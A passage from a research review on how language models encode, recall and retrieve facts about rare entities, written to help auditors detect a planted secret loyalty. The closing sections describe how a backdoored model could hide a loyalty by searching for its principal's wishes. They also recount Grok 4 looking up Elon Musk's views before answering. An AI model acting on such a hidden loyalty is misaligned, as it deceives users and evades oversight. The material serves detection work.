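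Models also invent answers about facts that appeared in their training text. Hron, Culp and colleagues (*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, 2024) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on a database of facts, each of which appeared once per pass in a fixed format. The models needed 20 or more passes to bring their error rate close to its minimum. On the smallest dataset, the largest and longest-trained model still gave wrong answers for about 5% of the facts it had seen, or about 1.5% when it always chose the most probable token. For facts that were not in the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time. An invented answer about a small firm therefore does not show that the firm was missing from the training text.

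Made-up names are still useful as controls, because an auditor can be sure that any details a model gives about them are invented. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave much the same way on nonexistent concepts as on rare ones. If a model praises a suspected principal but praises made-up firms with similar names just as much, the praise is weak evidence of a secret loyalty.

### Neurons tied to a single entity

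The features above show whether a name is familiar, but not whose name it is. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons in the feed-forward layers that each identify one entity. The title refers to a proposal in neuroscience that a person might have a brain cell that responds only to their grandmother. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer produces one number per token and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the hidden state.

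Yona and colleagues put each name into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each value as a $z$-score, the number of standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

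The score is higher for neurons that are strongly active and steady across prompts. A neuron with a mean activation of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, while one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 90. The researchers picked the highest-scoring neuron for each of 200 popular entities from PopQA.

In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the top neuron was in one of the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. This may be partly because the score is higher for neurons with steadier values. Neurons in early layers tend to be steadier because those layers have mixed in little of the rest of the prompt.

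The researchers then suppressed each neuron by multiplying its output by a negative number. Suppressing the neuron for Barack Obama cut a measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123 but left recall about Donald Trump at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppression substantially reduced recall about the entity without broadly disrupting the model.

To test whether activating a neuron is enough to recall an entity, the researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the hidden state at X to an average over many entities and then activated the neuron for the original entity, such as Obama. They counted the model as correct if the right answer's first token was among its five most probable. On 109 questions that the model got right when given the real name, activating the correct neuron led to a correct answer 63.3% of the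 time, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron and 1.8% for the average alone. But the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they note makes the result look better than a fixed strength would.

The same neuron usually ranked first for different spellings of "Barack Obama", for "FBI" and its full name, and for "Paris" in several scripts. Recall of facts can vary more between languages. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post that follows up on Ferrando and colleagues' English-only tests, reports that Gemma 2 2B places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

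Some of the neurons may be tied to a word in the name instead of the entity. In Yona and colleagues' full list, the football club Atlético de Madrid has the same top neuron as the city of Madrid, Helen of Troy has the same one as Troy, and the Empire of Japan has the same one as Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activity at the last token. Names that share a last word don't always share a neuron, since New Mexico and Mexico have different ones. But an auditor who finds a neuron for a company named "Bank of" followed by a city should check whether the neuron is tied to the city instead of the company.

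Results for other models were much weaker. The table shows how many of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test and how many of those also passed an activation test. The activation test compared the answer's probability with its probability when the prompt included the name.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
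| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Training for chat rarely changes an entity's top neuron, at least in Qwen. The chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

Yona and colleagues write that the clearest trends are for popular entities, but they tested only popular entities and don't break down the results by popularity within the 200. They do group the entities by type. In Qwen2.5-7B, neurons passed the suppression test for 26 of 48 people (54%), 56 of 82 locations (68%), four of six organizations, and 45 of 64 other entities (70%), most of them films and television series. Three of the six organizations are bands and none is a company. The neurons for some famous entities failed the test, including those for George Washington, Mark Twain and Italy.

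### Missing, spread out or overlooked?

If the same search found no neuron for an obscure firm, the model might have learned nothing about the firm, might store the information across many neurons, or might have a neuron for it that the search missed.

Small models may lack the relevant knowledge. Even for the popular entities whose neurons had passed the suppression test, Qwen2.5-7B had the right answer among its top five for only 109 of 262 questions. Both of Yona and colleagues' tests need facts that the model can already recall, so neither can work on an entity it recalls nothing about.

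In the largest models, missing knowledge explains much less. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of only five percentage points. The model could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, and the gap in recall between popular and rare facts was far larger than the gap in encoding. Even the rare facts came from Wikipedia, so the encoding rate for a firm without a page could be much lower.

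Some spreading of information across neurons seems unavoidable. Qwen2.5-7B has about 19,000 neurons per layer, or roughly 114,000 in the six layers where nearly all the entity neurons were. Gottesman and colleagues counted 7.3 million entities mentioned in English Wikipedia alone. Unless the model has learned almost none of the rarer ones, most entities must share neurons. Yona and colleagues found that activating several neurons at once helped with 42 of 79 entities, while activating a single neuron helped with 41. But all 79 had already passed a test that required a single neuron to matter, so the comparison cannot show how the model stores other entities.

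The search also misses entities the model has certainly learned about, such as Washington and Italy. In Llama 3.1 8B, only five neurons passed both tests, although the model can answer many questions about these 200 entities. Either Llama spreads such information more widely than Qwen does, or the method suits Llama less well. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per entity to locate a neuron, so some of Qwen's roughly 530,000 neurons will look steady by chance.

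To tell the three explanations apart, an auditor could first measure the probability the model assigns to a true statement about the firm, worded much like the original text. If the statement is no more probable than a false one, the model has probably not learned the fact. If it is more probable, the auditor could copy the entire hidden state at the firm's name into a prompt where X stands in for the name. If this produces the right answer but no single neuron does, the information is at the name but spread across neurons. If copying the hidden state also fails, the model may attach the fact to a longer passage instead of the name, as Allen-Zhu and Li found for people with only one biography. Neither Yona and colleagues nor Ferrando and colleagues ran this comparison on rare names.

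## Do larger models close the gap?

The largest models have learned nearly all the tested facts from little-read Wikipedia pages but still fail to produce many of them when asked. This gap is much smaller than a forecast based on 2022 models suggested. There is little evidence either way for people and firms without a Wikipedia page.

### The forecast of a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues based their forecast on the BLOOM models, which range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant training documents and plotted each model's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. The points lay close to a straight line:

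$$A(N) = a + b \log_{10} N$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in size. The line explained 98% of the variation between the models. To find the size needed for a target accuracy $A^*$, the researchers extended the line until it reached the target:

$$N^* = 10^{(A^* - a)/b}$$

A BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people or a strong system trained for such questions. That is a quintillion, nearly six million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of one quadrillion ($10^{15}$) for "competitive" accuracy, and according to its appendix, the estimate depends on the models and questions used.

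The extrapolation was fragile because the slope $b$ is in the exponent. The BLOOM models cover about 2.5 tenfold increases in size, and the forecast extends the line by almost seven more. If the line became 20% steeper after BLOOM-176B, the required size would fall 13-fold, and if it became twice as steep, about 2,400-fold. A close fit to the existing models provides little evidence about whether either would happen.

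Accuracy also can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. For questions of similar difficulty, an S-shaped curve is more plausible: small models get almost none right, then accuracy rises steeply before levelling off. Li's results roughly fit this pattern. A tenfold increase in size adds 7 percentage points in the easiest tier, where most models already do well, 30 points in the fourth tier and only 2 in the hardest. If the BLOOM models were near the bottom of such a curve, a straight line through their scores would greatly overestimate the size needed.

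Kandpal and colleagues also expected only small gains from a fivefold increase in training text, partly because different corpora tend to cover the same facts. But their test counted only direct answers that exactly matched an accepted answer, so it could not distinguish facts a model had never learned from facts it had learned but failed to produce.

### One fact, two tests

The Google Research study *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates these two kinds of failure. It introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark built from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, and tests 13 models on it. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

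To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and ask it to continue. In a second version, the same passage ends with a question asking for the bassist's name. The model responds eight times to each, and another model grades the responses. The score for a prompt $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

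where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses. The fact counts as encoded if the score is above 0.5 on either version.

To test recall, the researchers remove the passage and ask four questions. Two ask who the bassist was, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the three musicians from Friends Again. In each pair, one question is worded much like the article and the other more casually. The model counts as recalling the fact only if it scores above 0.5 on all four.

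The researchers run the recall test with and without thinking, which is text the model generates before its answer. They always test encoding without thinking, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts. The encoding test seems to miss few encoded facts, since models directly recalled a fact that had failed the encoding test in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

### Encoded but not recalled

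GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's full results for the least and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages:

| Measure | Least viewed | Most viewed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
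| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

Most of the difference therefore comes from recall. Multiplying the first two rows shows that Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled the encoded ones at the same rate, it would have directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts.

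The strict definition of recall may make this gap look larger than it would on a single question. If a model passed each question independently, 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, it would pass all four about 85% and 63% of the time, respectively, close to the actual results. The four questions concern the same fact, so they aren't independent, and the real difference per question is probably more than seven points. But an auditor who asks only one question should still expect a smaller gap than the table shows.

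Google and OpenAI don't disclose the sizes of these models, so the results can't show how much of the improvement comes from scale. The Gemma 3 models give better evidence because their sizes are public. The share of facts they failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

The share of facts that the models encoded but could not recall grew with model size, and the researchers conclude that scaling doesn't necessarily improve recall. Some of this growth is unavoidable. The smallest model encoded only about 15% of the facts, so the share it encoded but could not recall was at most 15%. A larger model encodes more facts, so it can fail to recall more of them even if it recalls a larger share of those it encoded.

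### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Models trained to think answered correctly more consistently when they did so. The researchers tested for consistency because thinking might only make a model's answers more varied, which could get it one correct response in eight instead of none without making it consistently correct. Gemma 3, which they only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to get at least one response right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. Thinking may therefore help recall only in models trained to use it, although these models also differ from Gemma 3 in size and other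 training.

Li found a much smaller benefit from thinking. Across 30 models tested with and without it, accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points, but it did not rise in the hardest tier. The average includes easy questions that most models already answered, and some models seem to have refused more often when thinking. The lack of a gain in the hardest tier fits the Google results if most of those facts were never encoded.

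Recall also depends on the direction of the question. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the original text and 74% when it was reversed. Thinking narrowed that gap from about nine points to two. When given four possible answers, most models did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. An auditor investigating who controls a firm should therefore ask about both the firm and the suspected owner, and also offer a list of names that includes the owner's.

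Further training can make a fact easier to recall without teaching it again. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can do this by rewarding the model's own rare correct answers. The method works only if the model already gives the correct answer occasionally.

An auditor can look for such answers by asking the same question many times. If the correct answer has probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

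$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the model names the right person 1% of the time, the auditor would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that name at least once. With that many attempts, a model might also name the right person by luck, so the auditor should check how often it gives the same name for made-up firms.

### Below the level of Wikipedia

Even the rare facts in the Google study come from Wikipedia, so the study did not test what models know about people and firms without a page. The researchers took the facts from the opening paragraphs of articles and chose ones that models were likely to have encoded. They note that developers probably prioritize Wikipedia when they assemble training text. A Wikipedia page with few readers may therefore have influenced a model more than a company's own website did.

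Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for rare facts in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. They wrote 1,094 questions on which these pages disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. Models had to answer from memory. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models show a large effect of size:

| Parameters | Gave at least one account, with no wrong answer | Gave both accounts |
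|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 18.7% | 1.7% |
| 9 billion | 58.5% | 12.3% |
| 27 billion | 75.0% | 19.5% |
| 122 billion | 85.5% | 28.2% |
| 397 billion | 91.5% | 32.3% |

The three strongest models gave neither account on only 2% to 3% of the questions. But the facts are less obscure than their origin suggests. Some of the subjects are famous, and the researchers kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers. A model also had two chances to be right, because either answer counted.

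When sources disagreed, even the best model gave both accounts only 52.4% of the time. Models gave both more often when more documents supported the less common account. For example, if sources disagree about who owns a company, a model may mention only the owner that most of them name, even if it has also learned about the other.

Three models in the *LLMpedia* study started from the same article and wrote about whatever it led to, but they shared only 7.3% of their subjects. One model's coverage of obscure subjects may therefore be a poor guide to another's, although small early differences could also have led the models to different topics.

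Li gives an example closer to an obscure organization. Hackergame is an annual computer security contest run by a Linux user group at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenge titles from the 2023 contest, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from multiple years. This is one anecdote about a contest with detailed public records, but it shows that models can learn a lot about a small group.

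### Estimating a model's size from what it has learned

Li designed *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate how many parameters a model has when its developer keeps the number secret. A model can't work out the year a museum opened from general principles, so it has to store that year, and its parameter count limits how many such facts it can store. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

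This slope is partly a result of how Li built the test. The first five tiers depend on which of five open models, from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters, could answer each question. By design, the smallest of these models should pass one of the seven tiers and the largest should pass five. That is a rise of 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. The slope therefore can't show how quickly larger models learn rare facts in general. The close fit is still informative, because most of the 93 models, from 19 developers, weren't used to sort the questions.

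The test also shows that newer models have learned no more of these facts than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If accuracy had improved as quickly as it does on reasoning tests, it would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. An auditor should therefore not expect a small new model to have learned as much about obscure firms as a large older one.

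Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the first version of the study gave unreliable size estimates for models whose sizes are secret. That version subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative tier score to zero, which mostly helped small models. This flattened the line relating score to model size, so a high score implied a very large model. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. After they corrected both problems, their estimates for the leading models fell from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

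The finding that models of a given size had not improved held in every check they ran. Li accepted the criticism that the method could not reliably estimate undisclosed model sizes. The revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers, and it gives ranges instead of single figures, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

### A newer forecast

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated the effects of size and rarity together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. As a proxy for how often a topic appeared in training text, they counted the papers about it in OpenAlex, a database of research. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

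$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $S$ is the number of papers. The function $\sigma$ gives the formula the S-shaped curve that the BLOOM forecast lacked. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality, with fitted values of $\alpha = 1.48$ and $\beta = 0.46$. A topic with one-tenth as many papers would therefore need about twice as many parameters ($10^{0.46/1.48} \approx 2$) to reach the same quality.

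DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million papers, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. That is 1/20,000 of the BLOOM forecast, but it is also an extrapolation. Recalculating it from the published values gives about 33 trillion, and changing $\alpha$ alone by one standard error gives anything from 18 to 65 trillion.

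The two topics also differ in how many correct answers exist. A model can name any ten of the 1.2 million papers on climate change, but for rural school dropout, ten is almost a third of all the papers counted. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores had almost no correlation with the number of papers (0.02), while the median correlation for the 38 models was 0.55. One very rare topic is weak evidence that the largest models still have a general problem with rarity.

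Larger models recalled papers that were less prominent. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the median was 806, and a paper with that many citations is still well known.

### What survives of the 2022 forecast

Larger models still learn more rare facts, and at a given size newer models have not caught up. But a quintillion parameters no longer looks like a realistic estimate of the size needed for high accuracy on rare facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro has less than 1/600,000 as many parameters, and it failed to give either account on only 3.9% of Pan and colleagues' questions. This comparison is indirect because none of these later studies reran the rare questions from the original forecast.

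The strongest models have learned all but a few of the Wikipedia facts researchers have tested, so the older explanation for errors on rare facts, that the model never learned them, seldom applies to those facts. It may still apply to many facts too obscure for Wikipedia. The best models answered only about a quarter of the questions in Li's hardest tier, though some of the failures may be refusals or failures of recall. To find out how many of these obscure facts the models never learned, researchers would need to run the encoding test on text about people and firms without a Wikipedia page.

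## What does retrieval change, and what does it leave as it was?

Retrieval adds documents to a model's input when a user asks a question. It helps most with the people and organizations the model has learned least about. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model's internal response to one of their names alone stays as weak as before. An auditor who examines only that response can therefore underestimate what the model could do after reading a single web page about the person or organization.

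### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks when Edna Thornquist became mayor of Little Marsh (both names are invented). The system turns the question into a search query, sometimes by having the model rewrite it. A search program called a retriever scores every passage in a collection against the query. The system then adds the few highest-scoring passages to the model's input along with the question, and the model generates an answer from both.

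BM25, a standard retriever that involves no neural network, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more, because the weight of a word $t$ is roughly

$$\log \frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 20 million passages, "mayor" might appear in 200,000 and "Thornquist" in ten, which gives weights of about 4.6 and 14.5. An unusual surname therefore makes the right passage easy to find, while a mayor called John Smith would be much harder.

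Neural retrievers turn the query and each passage into vectors and rank the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. This lets them match "mayor" to a passage that only uses the phrase "head of the town council".

### Early results

Kandpal and colleagues first tested what retrieval could achieve if the search always succeeded. They gave GPT-Neo models questions from Natural Questions together with the 300 words of Wikipedia text around each answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. The usual trend also reversed, and the models did better on questions with fewer relevant training documents. The researchers suggest that questions about rare facts tend to be simpler once the model has the text.

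They then used BM25 to retrieve three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The models improved at every frequency level and most on rare facts, although BM25 found the right paragraph slightly less often for those. Both tests used questions that Wikipedia could answer. If the only record of Edna Thornquist's election is in an unscanned local newspaper, retrieval can't help.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues added one retrieved paragraph to each PopQA question. GPT-Neo 2.7B with this help outperformed the much larger GPT-3 without it on the 4,000 least popular questions. Contriever, a neural retriever, gave better results than BM25 overall, but BM25 did better on the least popular entities. The table shows what happened when GPT-3 used Contriever:

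| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | Retrieved paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong with and without retrieval | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and made 10% wrong that had been right, for a net gain of seven percentage points. Most of these new errors were on popular entities, where GPT-3 could often answer correctly without retrieval but answered wrongly when given a bad paragraph.

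The researchers therefore proposed a rule they call adaptive retrieval. The system retrieves a paragraph only if

$$v(s) < \tau_r$$

where $v(s)$ is the number of page views of the question's subject, and $\tau_r$ is a threshold chosen separately for each relation, such as "director" or "place of birth". The best version answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. It combined Contriever with a technique in which GPT-3 writes its own background passage before answering. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from the rule, because there were few questions on which they did better without retrieval.

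### When search fails

*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a retrieved passage turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Asked where George H.W. Bush studied, GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale without retrieval. When BM25 supplied a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, the model answered Texas A&M. For the little-known novelist Ellen Litman, the model guessed Stanford without retrieval, and the retrieved passage led it to the correct answer, the University of Pittsburgh.

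BM25 was worst at finding rare facts about frequently mentioned subjects. It returned a passage containing the answer for fewer than 60% of questions about these facts, because many passages mention the subject but few state the fact. An agent might therefore have more trouble finding a minor shareholder of a famous bank than the owner of a small firm with one informative web page.

Neural retrievers also miss some entities consistently. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) took pairs of related Wikipedia entities, such as a church and its architectural style. They used one as the query and placed the other among 799 unrelated entities. Contriever ranked the related entity in the top 50 only about 11% of the time on average, compared with about 6% for random ranking. Other retrievers did much better, but all consistently missed some entities, and a simple model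 could partly predict which ones from an entity's vector alone.

A question about Edna Thornquist would be easier than this test, because her name would appear in both the question and the passage. This test is closer to a question that describes someone without naming them, such as "Which local officials opposed the quarry?"

### Models that decide when to search

Many current models work as search agents that decide whether to search, write their own queries, and can search again after reading the results. They can therefore also fail to search when they should.

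In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 about news that was probably too recent for their training text. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on 90% to 92% of the news questions but only 1% of the questions about widely known facts. With search, both answered 83% of the news questions correctly, compared with 37% and 24% without it. Mistral Small used search on only 39 of 191 news questions. It got 38 of those right, but on 90 of the remaining news questions it neither searched nor chose an answer.

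The wording of a question partly determines whether a model searches. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 questions about well-known facts. On news questions without such cues, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored clearly lower on a measure that rewards searching and then answering correctly. A question about a mayor elected in 1987 might therefore not trigger a search even if the model has learned nothing about that mayor. The study did not test such old, obscure facts.

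Models also differ in how often they search. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT searched the web for 140 and Claude for 825, according to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026).

The closest evidence on obscure organizations comes from questions about government services. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,097 multiple-choice questions from official web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia, and gave them to ten models that could search. Average accuracy was 65.6% for federal questions, 62.6% for state or provincial ones and 56.7% for local ones. They suspect that local sources are scarcer in training text, but they did not count how often each organization is mentioned there, and some cities are far better known than some federal agencies.

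More searching seems to have protected some models from this decline. GPT-5.4 searched on 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones, and it was slightly more accurate on the local ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on nearly every question at all levels, and its accuracy still fell by 22.5 points between federal and local questions. Averaged over all ten models, letting the model search freely raised accuracy by 10 points, while a single fixed retrieval step raised it by less than one point.

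Liu and colleagues also reran every failed question with the official page in the input. Almost all the errors disappeared, so the models could usually use the page correctly when it was provided. In the original runs, the model did not search in 34.5% of the failures, and it searched but did not find that page in another 37.6%. Some of this second group may be reading errors rather than search failures, because a model could have found the same information on another page and misread it.

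Finding evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the share of relevant evidence that agents found was 5 to 14 percentage points higher than the share of questions they answered correctly. The most accurate agent ran 14 searches for a typical question, while the least accurate ran 33, the most of any agent.

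In recent work, retrieval still helps most with rare entities. *Think Before You Link* (2026) had models match names in text to Wikipedia entries. Searching Wikipedia raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 3.8% overall, but by 18.8% for entities with few Wikidata statements and few language editions. Reasoning without search had no significant effect on rare entities, although thinking helps Gemini 3 Pro recall rare facts it has already encoded. Failed searches caused 72% of the remaining errors. Accuracy also fell more with sparse Wikidata entries than with low page views, so research based on page views may underestimate the effect of rarity.

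### Representations built from context

A model given only the name Edna Thornquist produces the same hidden states no matter how many times it has retrieved information about her before. If the input begins with a passage about her, later tokens can attend to it, so the hidden state at her name in the question can reflect what the passage says. This representation lasts only while the passage stays in the input.

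Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, measured how much of a name the hidden state at its last token contains. They inserted that state into the model together with a vector trained to make it write out the full name. Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, reproduced 64% of names exactly, and 93% when it also had the sentence the name came from. Without the sentence, the models did much better on names that are frequent in a large training corpus, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens in the name.

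The higher score mostly reflects copying, since the name was in the sentence. But to copy the right words, the model still has to identify where the name begins and ends. When Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences, Phi-2 reproduced at most 19% of them even with the sentence available. A model can therefore treat an unfamiliar name as a unit and look up its parts in the surrounding text, even if the last token's hidden state doesn't contain the whole name.

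The model's representation of the name in the question may also never take in the facts from a retrieved passage. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) gave Llama-2 and Phi-2 a passage containing the answer, then blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to other words. Blocking the subject's name in the question lowered the answer's probability by only 5%. Blocking the words in the passage that state the answer lowered it by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Geva and colleagues had found that blocking the name could lower the probability by up to 60% when there was no passage, though they tested other models. An auditor who probes only the representation of the name could therefore miss the information the model is using.

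Language models also seem to vary less in how they read a fact from a passage than in how they recall one. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that models use the same circuit for most questions they answer from a passage, and somewhat more varied circuits for questions they answer from memory. If this also holds for rare names, a model could use a page about an obscure mayor in much the same way as a page about a president.

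A model's hidden states differ depending on whether it draws an answer from a supplied passage or from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the hidden states at the first token of the answer in three models. The states for the two kinds of answer overlapped in the early layers and separated from the middle layers onward. An auditor could use this difference to check whether a model's statement about a firm came from the supplied text or from its training.

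A model may also represent the same fact differently at different positions in a text. *Slot Machines* (2026) uses texts such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." to test whether the model represents Alice's height at the words about Bob as well as at the words about her. Its probe has one direction for the current person and another for the previous one. A probe fitted only to the current entity could miss information about a firm mentioned a sentence earlier.

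A model can't always use the information that a probe can read from these temporary representations. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and showed models long sequences of steps between neighboring squares. The hidden states of neighboring words became more alike, so the models had represented the layout. Yet open models struggled to apply a simple rule such as "move two squares down". They did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. A retrieved page usually gives facts explicitly, as that list did, so this weakness may matter less for facts about a firm than for patterns a model has to infer from many documents.

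### When the text contradicts what the model learned

When an entity is rare, the model has learned less about it that could conflict with a retrieved passage. This fits Gottesman and colleagues' finding that facts are harder to override when their entities often appeared together in the pretraining data. They used prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and counted the override as successful if the model continued with "Rome".

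Edits worked better when the false answer had rarely appeared with the subject. After 10,000 training steps, 58% to 78% of edits succeeded, depending on how often the subject had appeared with each answer. Strongly associated facts became harder to edit after about one pass through the training text. Facts were easier to override if the model had switched between right and wrong answers on them during training.

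The prompt repeats the same words, so the model can succeed by copying "Rome" without representing anything new about France. The test shows which source determines the answer, but not whether the model has formed a usable representation of the entity. Still, the result suggests that a company's website would influence a model's answers more for an obscure company than for a famous one.

### What inspecting the name alone can miss

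A model that can search might store only the identity of the principal it favors and look up what that principal wants. Suppose someone has trained a model to favor a regional construction company. The model's parameters might contain little more than a link between the company's name and favorable treatment. When a task mentions the company, the model could look up its owners, rivals and current bids to work out what would help the company.

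None of the studies above tested a model with a planted loyalty, so this remains a possibility. An auditor can allow for it by examining the model both when it is given only the company's name and when it is given a page about the company. With the page, the auditor should look at the words that state the relevant facts as well as later mentions of the name.

A favorable page could also make an untampered model favor the company. To control for this, the auditor can repeat the test with the company's name replaced throughout the page by a made-up one. If the model favors the real company more, the difference must come from what the model associates with the two names, because the rest of the text is the same. That association could still be an ordinary one from pretraining, so the result would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove tampering.

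### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. The log displayed with the answer showed that the model had searched for Musk's stance and then searched his posts on X for words related to the conflict.

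The system prompt, xAI's standing instructions to the model, did not mention Musk's views. Willison guessed that the model connected itself with xAI and xAI with its owner. But in another user's test, the model searched for earlier statements by Grok instead and gave the opposite answer. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

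xAI treated the behavior as unintended. It explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The company changed the system prompt to require independent analysis. It also wrote there that the behavior was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

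According to xAI, nobody had put this behavior into the model on purpose, which would mean it was not a secret loyalty. But it shows that a deployed model can look up one person's current opinions without having stored them in its parameters. A test without web access would have missed the searches, and a test with only one wording of the question might have too.

Musk is also one of the most famous people alive, and many texts connect him with xAI and Grok. A model would be much less likely to learn by accident that it was connected to an obscure owner. Someone who wanted the model to consult that owner's views would have to train the connection into it or place it where the model would find it. The model would still have to search for those views, so an auditor with access to the search logs could look for queries that name the same little-known person across unrelated tasks.

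## Do sparse autoencoders miss rare names?

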